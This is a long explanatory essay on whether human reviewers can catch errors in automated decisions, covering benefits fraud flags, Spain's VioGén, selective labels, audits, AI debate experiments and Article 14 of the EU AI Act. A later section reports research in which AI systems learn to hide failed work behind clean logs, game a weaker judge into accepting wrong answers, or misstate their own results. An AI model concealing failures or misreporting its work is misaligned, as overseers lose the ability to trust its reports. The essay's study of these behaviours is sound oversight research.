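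An office can also select cases by how much harm a mistake would do. One of the graders concentrated on students whom the AI might have failed wrongly, reasoning that a few extra marks don't hurt anyone. A benefits office could insist on an inquiry before it stops or reclaims a benefit, keep paying until it has an answer, and check decisions in the claimant's favour more lightly. That protects the bakery worker while someone rings the bakery. It's riskier for a claimant who turns out not to be entitled, because the amount she has to repay grows every month. Large repayments were one of the things the Dutch office had hoped its model would prevent.

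## How can reviewers find out whether the system was right?

To decide how much checking to pay for, a benefits office needs to know how often its system is wrong and how many of the wrong outputs its case handlers catch. It can't measure either without ground truth for at least some of its cases. Case handlers need ground truth too, because they can't learn which of their doubts were justified if they never hear how the claims turned out.

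What an office usually has instead is a log showing how often reviewers accepted the output. Such logs are easy to misread.

### What an agreement rate leaves open

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again after she has reported him. An officer goes through a questionnaire with the woman and marks each of 35 risk indicators as present or absent. The system adds up the weighted answers and assigns one of five risk levels, which determines how much police protection she gets. According to the EDPS, an external audit found that officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases.

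*The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, an organisation that studies the social effects of technology, takes the 95% figure from a 2014 work by Zurita Bayona. Eticas could not have measured it because the ministry never granted its request for the data. Spain has since introduced a new version of the system, VioGén 2, with a new assessment protocol (Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory, 2025). The 95% figure is therefore weak evidence about what Spanish police do today, and even an exact, current figure would not show whether they review the scores well.

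In each of three hypothetical police forces, officers receive 1,000 risk scores and change 50, so all three have an agreement rate of 95%.

| Police force | Wrong scores | Wrong scores changed | Right scores changed | Wrong scores left standing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good system, careful officers | 60 | 48 | 2 | 12 |
| Good system, officers who change scores at random | 60 | 3 | 47 | 57 |
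| Poor system, officers who object only to the most obvious errors | 300 | 50 | 0 | 250 |

In the third force every change was justified, and a quarter of the women still ended up with the wrong score.

VioGén's rules make its agreement rate even harder to interpret. Eticas reports that officers could raise a score but not lower it, so an officer who thought a score was too high had to accept it, and this would appear in the log as agreement. The officer had also filled in the questionnaire used to calculate the score, so accepting it partly meant agreeing with her own answers.

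Officers can also change a score without reviewing the case carefully, and an agreement rate would count that change as independent judgment. Del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes the case of a woman who reported her husband and asked for a protection order. The algorithm rated her risk as low, and the officers reduced it to the lowest level without making any further inquiries. (The reduction conflicts with Eticas' account of the rules, which may have been different at the time.) In 2020 a Spanish court found against the interior ministry for failing to protect her properly.

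To find out whether the ratings were too low, researchers would have to compare the rate of later attacks at each level with the rate the level was supposed to represent, because a count of deaths isn't enough. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) mentions a New York Times investigation from the year before, which found that dozens of murdered women had earlier been rated at no risk or low risk. But about 60,000 active cases were in the two lowest levels in 2021, according to Eticas' figures, and even a small risk, correctly estimated, will lead to some deaths among that many women. The interior ministry hasn't often allowed academics access to the data, according to the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*.

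### When the answer arrives

How hard it is to get ground truth depends a lot on the task.

| When the truth becomes available | Example | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soon | Does the April payslip show 700 euros or 1,400? | Someone has to check |
| Late | Will the borrower default? Did the scan miss a cancer? | The system or the staff may have changed by then |
| Only for some cases | Would a rejected applicant have repaid? | The decision prevents anyone from finding out |
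| Never | Will this applicant make a good doctor? | People disagree about what the right answer is |

Late answers can also be ambiguous. If a doctor diagnoses breast cancer two years after a clear mammogram, the reader may have missed the tumour, or the tumour may have developed since. Someone has to look at the old image again, but knowing where the tumour is makes it easier to see.

The last row includes selection for medical school. *Artificial or intelligent?* calls the lack of consensus about what makes a good doctor "the criterion problem". Even with a consensus, someone would have to measure the agreed qualities, and researchers have often resorted to supervisors' ratings. For tasks without a clear ground truth, the EDPS recommends giving reviewers criteria for judging whether a decision is good. An office can check whether its reviewers apply these criteria, but not whether the criteria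 are right.

### Selective labels

The third row of the table shows what researchers call the selective labels problem. The "label" is the true outcome of a case, and it is selective because an earlier decision determined whether anyone would observe it.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls meeting the problem as a student consultant to a company that made very small loans. The company wanted to know whether a machine learning system could make better decisions than its human loan officers had. If an officer had approved a loan that the system would have refused, the repayment records showed who was right. But there were no repayment records to check for loans that an officer had refused and the system would have approved.

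Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants. Of the 600, 540 repay and 60 default, so the lender knows it made 60 mistaken approvals. If all 400 rejected applicants would have defaulted, 940 of its decisions were right, but if they would all have repaid, only 540 were. The lender's accuracy is therefore between 54% and 94%, and another ten years of the same kind of records wouldn't narrow that range.

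If a reviewer overturns a loan refusal and the borrower defaults, she and her manager will hear about it. But she never finds out when she confirms a refusal that was wrong, so she could do this for years and reasonably conclude from her own experience that the system never wrongly refuses a loan.

The lender also can't assume that rejected applicants resemble accepted ones. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) states the difference formally. A model trained on the available outcomes estimates P(Y | X, D = 1), the chance of outcome Y for people with recorded features X whom a human decision D has selected. The lender wants P(Y | X), the chance for everyone with those features. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues point out in *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) that testing a credit model only on accepted clients will overestimate its performance, because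 an earlier model rated those applicants safest.

The two probabilities are equal if approval depended only on what is in the record, because the lender can then compare accepted and rejected applicants with similar records. They can differ if staff used other information. Kozodoi and colleagues give the example of an applicant whom the model would accept but staff reject because of a County Court Judgment (a British court order to pay a debt), which the model doesn't use. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) describes the same problem with judges who know things that the data don't include.

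This result complicates the case for giving reviewers independent evidence. The more a reviewer relies on facts the system didn't have, the less her employer can use the people she approved to draw conclusions about those she rejected. The employer can reduce this problem by having her record what she learned and how it affected her decision.

Lenders can avoid selective labels by approving some loans at random. Kozodoi and colleagues had data on such loans, which show how a sample of all applicants behave, not just the promising ones. Their results suggest that correcting for the missing outcomes when evaluating a model could raise profits by about 8% if the lender uses the corrected estimate to decide how many applicants to accept. Guessing the missing outcomes to train a better model had only modest potential.

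An experiment can also compare two groups of reviewers without revealing any of the missing outcomes. D'Amour explains how, drawing on a paper by Ben-Michael and colleagues. Suppose a lender randomly assigns 1,000 applicants to officers who see the AI's advice and 1,000 to officers who don't.

| | Approved and repaid | Approved and defaulted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Officers with the AI's advice | 560 | 50 |
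| Officers without it | 540 | 60 |

Nobody knows how many good applicants either group of officers refused. But because the assignment was random, both sets of applicants should contain about the same number of people who would repay. If the first group of officers approved 20 more of these people, it must have refused about 20 fewer. It also approved 10 fewer people who defaulted, so it made about 30 fewer errors in total. The method shows how many more errors one group made than the other, but not how many either made, and it assumes that the same decision leads to the same outcome whoever makes it. A lender could use the same design to test whether officers make fewer errors when they can see applicants' bank statements.

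The trick doesn't work for an AI that would decide alone, because the AI would approve some people whom every officer refused. For a comparison with one group of officers, the uncertainty in the difference has a width of

(1 + ℓ) × (share of applicants whom the officers refused and the AI would approve)

where ℓ is the cost of a wrongful refusal relative to a bad loan. If the share is 10% and the two errors are equally costly, the width is 20% of all applicants. These people could be 100 bad loans that the officers avoided or 100 wrongful refusals that the AI would have corrected.

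Random approval is harder to defend outside lending. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), selective labels are pervasive wherever decisions screen people in or out. A judge learns whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if she releases him. In child welfare, *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) notes that some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, are visible only for reports that staff chose to investigate. Benefits fraud statistics omit fraud by claimants whom nobody flags or investigates.

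Acting on an output can also change the outcome. If VioGén rates a woman's risk as high, the police protect her, and no attack follows, the rating may have been wrong or the protection may have worked. Comparing her with similar women who got no protection would help show which explanation is right, but Eticas cites researchers who consider such a control group impossible for legal, ethical and social reasons.

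### Proxy labels

When people can't observe the outcome they care about, they often use a proxy label, a measurement that stands in for that outcome, as when an arrest is treated as evidence of an offence. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* gives the example of using a patient's healthcare costs to estimate how much care they need. It advises people who publish health data to document how they produced each label and which labels carry a high risk of bias.

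Using a proxy, such as arrests for reoffending, can make a biased system look accurate and a good reviewer look bad. Suppose 20% of the people released in each of two districts commit another offence, but the police arrest half of the offenders in one district and a quarter in the other. The recorded rates are then 10% and 5%. A system that rates people in the first district as twice as risky will match the records. A reviewer who knows how the districts are policed and treats their residents alike will appear to introduce errors.

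VioGén's developers face a version of this problem. Eticas notes that historical data include rearrests and reconvictions, but not every repeated attack. It also cites a Spanish survey in which only 21.7% of women who had suffered violence from a partner had reported it. Women who have already gone to the police once may be more likely to do so again, but a system could still look safer than it is because many later attacks are never recorded.

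Reviewers can't detect a bad proxy by collecting more data of the same kind. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (2023) explains that observational data alone can't show whether a difference between groups is real or comes from biased labels. It suggests comparing the label with other proxies, examining a subset of records more closely, or running a dedicated experiment.

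### Random audits

A benefits office can often investigate a claim fully if it is willing to pay for the work. In a random audit, the office picks claims at random and has an investigator establish the facts of each from payslips, bank statements and interviews, preferably without seeing the system's output or the reviewer's decision. The office needs to include claims the system passed as well as those it flagged, because auditing only flagged claims would miss the ones wrongly passed.

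If a share p of the decisions are wrong, the chance that one randomly chosen decision is right is 1 − p. The chance that all n decisions in a sample are right is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one wrong decision is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1%, the chance that a sample of 300 cases includes at least one error is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Rarer errors require much larger samples. The hours in the table are based on half an hour per investigation, which is optimistic.

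| Share of decisions that are wrong | Cases needed for a 95% chance of finding an error | Hours of work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 | 15 |
| 5% | 59 | 30 |
| 1% | 299 | 150 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,498 |

If reviewers check 300 decisions and find no errors, that is fairly good evidence that the error rate is below 1%. But even at a rate of 0.5%, an office that makes 20,000 decisions a year would get 100 of them wrong. If reviewers find one error in the 300, they can estimate the rate only roughly, since it could be anything from about 0.01% to 1.8%.

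The result also applies only to the population as a whole. If 2% of claimants are seasonal workers, the sample will contain about six of them. Even if the system were wrong about a third of all seasonal workers, the audit would have about a 9% chance of finding none of these errors. To get the same assurance about seasonal workers, the office would have to investigate about 300 of them.

The formula also assumes that the investigator recognises every error in the sample. If she recognises only half of them, the chance of finding at least one falls from 95% to 78%. An auditor who checks cases against the same tax register that the system used will find none of the errors that came from the register, however many cases she examines.

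Finally, auditors who find errors in the system's outputs learn almost nothing about whether reviewers catch them. At an error rate of 1%, a sample of 300 outputs contains about three wrong ones. If the case handler caught two of the three, the share of errors she catches overall could be almost anything. Auditors would need to investigate about 10,000 outputs to find 100 wrong ones.

Audits usually come too late to help the people whose cases they review. The EDPS points out that a wrong decision may already have done harm by the time a sample is reviewed, and that people outside the sample may never learn of errors in their own cases. It recommends choosing samples that represent different groups and using the findings to improve the system and the training of its operators. Audits can show where it would be worth gathering evidence before a decision takes effect, but they can't replace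 that evidence.

### Planted cases

When real errors are rare, an office can plant artificial ones for its reviewers to find. Airport security does this with Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictitious threats into X-ray images of baggage at unpredictable moments. According to the EDPS, the screener has to react in real time and immediately learns whether she spotted or missed the fake threat. The EDPS recommends similar exercises for people who oversee automated decisions, mainly to keep them alert.

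Planted flags are also an easy way to measure how well reviewers do. A benefits office could add 100 false flags to the case handlers' normal work over a few months. If the handlers cancel 60 of them, their hit rate for this type of error is 60%, give or take about 10 percentage points, and nobody had to investigate 10,000 claims. The office also has to plant correct flags, since a handler who cancels everything would otherwise score 100%. With both kinds, it can measure how well handlers tell false flags from correct ones separately from how readily they cancel flags in general.

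A test with planted errors only covers the kinds of error someone thought to plant. An office that has never heard of duplicated payroll returns won't plant one. If handlers can recognise planted cases by their odd names or tidy paperwork, the test measures how well they spot planted cases rather than real errors. Frequent planted errors may also make people more alert. That helps if the office keeps planting them, but a one-off test will then overstate how well people usually catch errors.

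Planted cases can test what reviewers need to see. The office could create a fictitious claimant whose wage is recorded twice and give half the handlers her payslip. Handlers with only the record can't reliably tell her from someone who really earned the 1,400 euros shown, so if they do badly, the cause is missing information rather than inattention. If those with the payslip also do badly, missing information isn't the only problem. A fresh inquiry is harder to simulate, because a conscientious handler may phone the claimant's fictitious employer. The office would need someone to answer that call, and it would have to stop the claim before a real payment or demand went out.

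### Later outcomes and appeals

Offices also receive some ground truth without looking for it, when a borrower defaults, a claimant wins an appeal or something terrible happens. The people who made the original decisions can learn from these outcomes only if someone tells them. The office also has to keep the system's output and the evidence the reviewer saw at the time, since later records may differ.

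Spain's Ministry of the Interior has set up a committee to analyse the circumstances of each gender-violence murder. Such a committee may find that an officer misunderstood an answer or that a question failed to capture a threat. But if it reviews only the deaths, it can't tell how often the same answer appears in cases where nothing happened.

Successful appeals are also selective labels. In the Dutch childcare review, most parents never objected or asked for a revision. Their decisions may have been correct, or they may not have known how to object, or they may have given up. People also rarely appeal against mistakes in their own favour. A low number of successful appeals is therefore poor evidence of accuracy, but a cluster about the same employer or rule is a good reason to investigate.

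Judges can learn the wrong lesson from feedback that arrives one striking case at a time, as the weaker bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did when they became harsher after one violent arrest in an unrelated case. A judge would learn more by comparing the share of all her released defendants who went on to offend with the same figure for colleagues with similar cases, although this comparison would still leave out the people she detained.

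### Testing whether oversight works

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, a position paper that reports no experiment, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) discuss how an auditor might establish that an organisation's human oversight is effective. At one extreme, the auditor uses a checklist to check whether the reviewer has been told about automation bias, whether she has had training, and whether there is a stop button. This is quick, but an office could pass even if its reviewers missed every error.

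The other extreme is an empirical test, in which reviewers monitor the system for a set period while researchers record whether the reviewers detect wrong or problematic outputs, intervene when needed, and override those outputs accurately. Researchers could also compare designs, such as different explanations given to different groups of reviewers. Langer and colleagues expect empirical testing to be expensive. It requires people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction, the results may not apply in another setting, and nobody has settled how often to repeat the test after a software update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by running an empirical test where the checklist gives no clear result.

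A test of whether reviewers catch a system's errors needs cases with known answers. Otherwise, when a reviewer overrides an output, researchers can't tell whether she caught an error or raised a false alarm. They can use planted cases or old cases that someone has fully investigated. Old cases can leave out some kinds of error, though. A test for loan officers built from past loans with known repayment contains only people whom the lender approved. It can show whether officers catch bad loans, but it includes no wrongly rejected applicants, so an officer who never notices a wrongful refusal could still get full marks.

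In some cases, there is no answer for reviewers to find. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery can be observed. It evaluates predictions against the outcome for patients whose cases are certain, and against experts' guesses about what would have happened for those whose cases are uncertain. A test of reviewers could also report the two kinds of case separately. A high score on the uncertain cases would mean that the reviewer agrees with the experts, who may be wrong.

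Langer and colleagues raise a related difficulty with fairness, which has several definitions that no system can satisfy simultaneously. The testers have to choose one before they can say which outputs a reviewer should have caught. For example, a hiring system might select equal shares of men and women but reject a larger share of qualified women than of qualified men. A reviewer who objects to this result will pass or fail the test depending on which definition the testers chose.

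## Can other AI systems stand in for evidence the reviewer cannot see?

Some experiments seem to contradict the claim that a reviewer needs evidence about the case. In these experiments, a judge decides which of two answers about a text is right without reading it. Two AI systems that have read the text each defend one of the answers, and the judge usually picks the right one. If this worked for benefit claims, the office could have two AI systems argue about a flag instead of showing the case handler a payslip.

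The experiments are part of research on scalable oversight, or how to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors or are better at the task. Irving and colleagues proposed debate for this purpose in 2018, in the hope that defending a false answer against a capable opponent is harder than defending a true one.

### A judge who can't read the story

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used difficult questions about science-fiction stories. Each question had a right answer and a plausible wrong one. They gave the story to two copies of a language model and told each copy which answer to defend. In each of three rounds, both copies wrote an argument of up to 150 words and then read the other's.

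The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly. The judge was told to trust only verified quotations, then read the debate and chose an answer.

For comparison, other judges heard from a single AI adviser, which defended the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

| Judges | No help | One adviser | Debate | With the story |
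| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% or more (estimate) |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% | 93% |

People who read a debate of at most 900 words therefore scored almost as high as the estimate for people who had the whole story. The true gap may be larger, because the 89% comes from an earlier study and Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every careful reader had answered correctly.

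*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports a wider test with nine sets of questions and only language models as judges. Three of the sets came with an article that the judge couldn't see. On these, judges were more accurate after a debate than with one adviser, and all but the weakest were more accurate after a debate than without help. But every judge did best when it could read the article. On the other six sets, where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate had little or no advantage over the judge answering alone.

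An adviser that has to defend the wrong answer half the time is a poor model of a real AI system, which usually recommends the answer it rates as most likely to be correct. Kenton and colleagues therefore also examined cases where the adviser defended its own choice. Judges accepted wrong answers about as often as right ones, so their d' was close to zero. When an opponent argued against the adviser's choice, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers and slightly more of the right ones.

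On the questions with a hidden article, however, judges who heard only the adviser were more accurate overall. The adviser had chosen the right answer 88% of the time, so judges could score well by agreeing with it, without catching its mistakes.

### What the quotation check contributes

The judge in the story experiment doesn't have the story but does receive evidence from it, because neither debater can change a verified quotation. Khan and colleagues tested how much this matters by having the debaters argue without quotations, quote without arguing, or do both. A language model judge was least accurate with arguments alone and most accurate with quotations alone. The debaters' own words evidently helped the wrong side more than the right one. Kenton and colleagues think this suggests that the quotation check contributed more to accuracy than the arguments did.

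A calculation with invented figures shows why checking quotations matters. Suppose the debater with the right answer can find a supporting passage for 80% of questions and the debater with the wrong answer for 20%, independently. Only the right side has a passage in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of debates, and only the wrong side in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. In the remaining 32%, both sides have one or neither does, so the judge has to guess. A judge who follows the quotations will be right in 64% + 16% = 80% of debates. If nobody checks the quotations and debaters invent whatever they can't find, both sides always have a passage, and the judge's accuracy falls to 50%.

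Real judges may do better than 50% without a check, because an invented passage can contradict itself or something the judge already knows. The models in the story experiment also tended to concede when they had to defend a wrong answer. But Khan and colleagues limit their conclusion to debates with verified evidence. Without it, they write, a debater could make up a version of the story in which the wrong answer is correct, and the judge could not tell.

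The opponent also matters because a genuine passage can mislead if the next sentence changes its meaning. An opponent who has the text has a reason to quote that sentence, but a single adviser does not. When people with a single adviser went wrong, it was most often because they failed to get the key quotations out of an adviser defending the wrong answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in this single-adviser situation. A case handler who has only a flag and its explanation is in the same situation.

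A quotation check also can't show that the source is true. *Beyond Risk Cues* (2026) describes a system in which AI debaters argue over whether a video is a scam. Software checks that their citations match the video's text or frames, and a judge separately decides whether the original material supports the conclusion. In the bakery case, a debater could quote the register's figure of 1,400 euros, and the software would verify the quotation because the figure appears in the register.

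The limit on explanations also applies to debates, since a transcript can't contain more information about the claimant's income than the two AI systems had. If both have only the register, they can't establish that the bakery's return arrived twice, however long they argue. If one of them can open the payslip and quote the 700 euro figure, and software checks the quotation against the document, the case handler gets the evidence she needs without searching the file.

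The experiments therefore show that a reviewer doesn't have to read all the underlying material herself. She can rely on AI systems to find the relevant passages, as long as the material contains the answer, the systems have access to it, and the passages reach her unaltered. This saves more work when the file is long. The stories were about 7,000 tokens (roughly 5,000 words), so a judge could have read one in under half an hour, but a reviewer can't read a thousand-page file for every flag.

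### Debates with no text to check

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have tested debate without checked quotations from a hidden text. In Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptical, judged whether claims about it were true. The AI systems received reference sources to cite. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63% to 70%. With a single adviser that was right half the time, accuracy barely changed (61% before, 60% after).

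That average doesn't show how easily one adviser could mislead judges. When the adviser disagreed with them, 75% of judges who were wrong switched to the right answer, but 51% of those who were right switched to the wrong one. Judges resisted wrong advice more often than right advice, but the difference corresponds to a d' of only about 0.65.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose scientific topics that few people know about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and collected 507 human judgments across five experiments. Debate raised individual judges' accuracy from 41% to 58%, while the accuracy of judges with one adviser fell from 51% to 49%. The debate group started lower and so had more mistakes to correct. Its final score is not far above the 50% expected from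 guessing, and well below the 88% in the story experiment. The tasks differ too much to attribute the whole gap to verified quotations, but the result gives no reason to think debate works without them.

Debate helped language models less consistently than it helped people as judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

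Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, help explain such mixed results. They used programming problems and logic puzzles, and hid no information from the judge. One model proposed a solution and argued for it, a second model of equal strength said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They tested five pairs of stronger and weaker models.

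In three pairs, adding the critic lowered the judge's acceptance rate for wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points. The judge rejected correct solutions about as often as before, so its sensitivity increased. A critic could, for example, name an input on which a program fails, and the judge could work through that input. A single critique helped about as much as a longer exchange.

In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked solutions much less often once it had a critique to read. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Still, an office that adds a second AI system should find out whether its reviewers keep checking for themselves, and whether the two systems miss the same errors.

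### What training rewards when raters see only part of the work

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train AI systems, people compare a system's attempts at a task and say which they prefer. Training then makes the preferred behaviour more likely. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when these raters see only part of what the system did.

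In the paper's main example, an AI assistant installs software and the rater sees only a log. Suppose a working installation is worth 1 and a failed one 0. If the log shows an error, the rater knows the installation failed and gives it 0. If the log is clean, she thinks there is an 80% chance that the installation worked, so she gives it 0.8. A failure that leaves a clean log therefore gets 0.8, while one that the assistant reports openly gets 0. Training will favour the concealed failure, although the rater judged sensibly from what she saw and nobody wanted this result.

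As concealed failures become more common, a clean log becomes weaker evidence of success. But the rater never sees those failures, so she has no reason to lower her estimate of 80%. Lang and colleagues show that the gap between apparent and real performance would disappear if raters knew exactly how the system behaves and reasoned perfectly about it, a condition they call unrealistic. An audit of the actual installations could bring raters closer to that knowledge by showing how often a clean log hides a failure.

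More generally, they measure overestimation as

max(0, G_obs − G)

where G is the real value of what the system did and G_obs is the value a rater would expect from what she can see. In the example, the concealed failure has an overestimation of 0.8 − 0 = 0.8.

They prove that if such training produces a system that falls short of the best possible one, the system will make its work look better than it is (deceptive inflation), accept some waste or harm to make a good impression (overjustification), or do both. An assistant would be overjustifying if it phoned the bakery three times because raters like to see calls. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater, and it doesn't show how often either problem occurs in real systems.

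Training can sometimes correct for what raters can't see. In small experiments, Lang and colleagues got better results when their training method accounted for the rater's limited view. But the method requires knowing what the rater believes about what she can't see, and in some cases her feedback still fits several accounts of what she wants.

Full access isn't enough if the reviewer can't evaluate what she sees. In Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a weaker model judged a stronger model's solutions to maths problems, and training rewarded the solutions it accepted. The judge could read every solution, but the stronger model still learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so rewards rose while accuracy fell. The researchers could detect this because they had the correct answers, which they kept out of the training.

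Adding a critic that argued against each solution largely prevented the decline. It also raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for a model that trained on the right answers. But the critic could exploit the judge too. Without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, so the researchers had to cap its objections at 150 words.

### An agent's account of its own work

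The model in *When Your AIs Deceive You* leaves out cases where an AI system directly tells the rater what happened. The paper's example is a system that manages someone's investments and assures them that the value is rising when it is falling. AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with software tools, often report directly on their own work.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they check agents that write software. Twelve of them worked at the same company as the researchers. The developers mostly inspected the finished work, using tools that show which lines of code have changed, and looked at test results. Some read every line of code that would go into an existing product, but many were less strict with prototypes.

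They rarely looked at logs of the agent's actions or at its written reasoning, and when they did, they skimmed. They usually gave the agent small tasks, so they could often wait and check the result.

The developers also took a lot on trust. Many assumed that the agent had followed the agreed plan, and treated passing tests as proof that the code was right. One skimmed the agent's final summary to see that it "did the right thing based on what it said". Some deferred to the agent on unfamiliar material. One developer reviewed every line of a feature and thought the code looked fine, but hadn't known the programming language a month earlier. That developer had full access to the code but little knowledge to judge it with. Another gave the same task to two agents and was more confident when they agreed, though both could have made the same mistake.

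These shortcuts save time, but the study didn't measure how many errors they let through. Dhanorkar and colleagues also note that agents don't always do what they say they are doing, so a reviewer has to know whether she is reading the agent's own report or a record that something else produced.

| What the reviewer reads | What produces it | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan | The agent, often with the developer, before the work | Anything the agent then did differently |
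| Summary or written reasoning | The agent | Whatever the agent got wrong or left out |
| Comparison of the code before and after | A separate program | Effects outside the code, such as a deleted database |
| Test results | A testing program, sometimes running tests the agent wrote | Faults that no test covers |
| Action log | Ideally, software that the agent can't alter | Whether the actions were right |

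Test results are independent of the agent's report when the developer runs the tests herself, because a mistake in the report can't change them. If the agent runs the tests and reports that they passed, the developer has only that report to rely on. Even tests she runs herself can miss faults, and Dhanorkar and colleagues cite earlier studies of code changes that passed their tests but didn't work.

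Suppose the benefits office has an agent phone the bakery, and the agent writes, "The employer confirmed the April wages." So far the case handler has only another AI output, though she might mistake it for a fresh inquiry. The office's phone system can show that a call took place, and a recording would show what the agent asked and what the bakery said. If the agent asked only whether the bakery had sent the tax authority an April return for the claimant, the bakery would truthfully have said yes, and the duplicate would still be in the register.

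## Does Article 14 require access to the facts of the case?

Article 14 does not expressly require that reviewers be shown the evidence about a case. Such a duty might still follow from its general requirement that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively. Courts have not yet had to decide this, because the requirement doesn't apply until December 2027, so for now lawyers can only argue from the wording and purpose of the Act.

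### The five abilities in Article 14(4)

Article 14(4) lists five things that reviewers must be able to do once the provider has supplied the system. The table summarises them from the European Commission's consolidated text, which includes the July 2026 amendments. It also shows what each might give the case handler who receives the bakery worker's flag.

| Point | What the reviewer must be able to do | What it might give the case handler |
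| --- | --- | --- |
| (a) | Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor its operation, including for anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance | A statement that one flag in ten proves wrong |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | A warning not to trust a score of 0.92 too readily |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | An account of what 0.92 means and which factor raised it most |
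| (d) | Decide, in any particular situation, to disregard, override or reverse the output | A button that cancels the flag |
| (e) | Intervene in the system's operation or bring it to a safe halt | A way to switch off the flagging |

A case handler with all five abilities on the list would still have no sign that the bakery's payroll return reached the tax authority twice. The list covers only the system's capacities, limitations, operation and output. As Sterz and colleagues observe, it doesn't mention the system's input. It also doesn't mention evidence from outside the system.

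The Commission's original proposal also had no provision on access to the facts of individual cases. The Berkman Klein Center's *Translational model for Human Oversight measures*, which applies the proposal to an education system in Helsinki, quotes the earlier wording. The proposal would have required reviewers to "fully understand" the system's capacities and limitations, whereas the final text requires them to "properly understand" the relevant ones. The proposal also qualified the whole list with "as appropriate to the circumstances", which became "as appropriate and proportionate". These changes made the list somewhat less demanding but added nothing about individual cases.

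### The argument for an implied duty

An argument that Article 14 includes a duty to supply evidence has to start from its first two paragraphs. Article 14(1) requires a result, that people can effectively oversee the system while it is in use. Article 14(2) gives the purpose of that oversight, which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Sterz and colleagues read this as setting a minimum level of effectiveness for oversight measures. Suppose most of a benefits system's wrong flags come from false entries in the wage register, and case handlers can't detect those entries from their screens. Their oversight then does little to reduce the main risk. On this reading, a provider could supply all five abilities in Article 14(4) and still breach Article 14(1).

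Paragraph 2 supports the argument in two ways. It covers risks that arise when people use the system for its intended purpose, not only risks from misuse or breakdowns. It also refers in particular to risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, which include rules on data governance and accuracy. A duplicated payroll return that goes undetected despite good data governance seems to be that kind of risk.

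Recitals, the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, aren't binding, but courts use them to work out the purpose of the binding text. According to *Recital 73*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, it is essential, as appropriate, that systems include mechanisms to "guide and inform" reviewers so that they can make informed decisions about whether, when and how to intervene. The recital's two reasons for intervening are to avoid negative consequences or risks and to stop a system that doesn't perform as intended. Only the first reason covers the bakery worker's flag, because the benefits system performed as intended when it compared two figures and found a gap.

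Some of the five abilities are also of little use without evidence about the case. A warning about automation bias, under point (b), does little for a reviewer who has no information besides the system's output. Point (d) lets her disregard the output "in any particular situation", so she needs a way to tell which cases call for that.

The Berkman Klein Center's paper recommends something close to independent evidence under this point. It discusses software that identifies vocational students who may need extra support, and suggests that engineers give educators access to data other than the AI's so that they can fall back on their own analysis. Under point (e), it suggests that educators should still be able to reach student records while the AI is switched off. That seems sensible for a benefits office too, because staff who can see claims only through the flagging system will be reluctant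 to switch it off. The paper offers these as proposals for implementing the list well and doesn't claim that the law requires them.

Point (a) is a better argument for audits than for a payslip in every file. Suppose the provider has stated that 95% of flags are right, but in this office only 80% are. That is surely unexpected performance, and nobody can discover it from the outputs and explanations alone. The office would need ground truth for a sample of flags, which it could get from a random audit.

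EU lawyers would add the principle of effet utile, under which courts prefer a reading that gives a rule practical effect. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), an analysis of a code for general-purpose AI models, the usual method is to consider the ordinary meaning of the words, then the surrounding provisions and the purpose, along with general principles of EU law, especially effet utile and proportionality.

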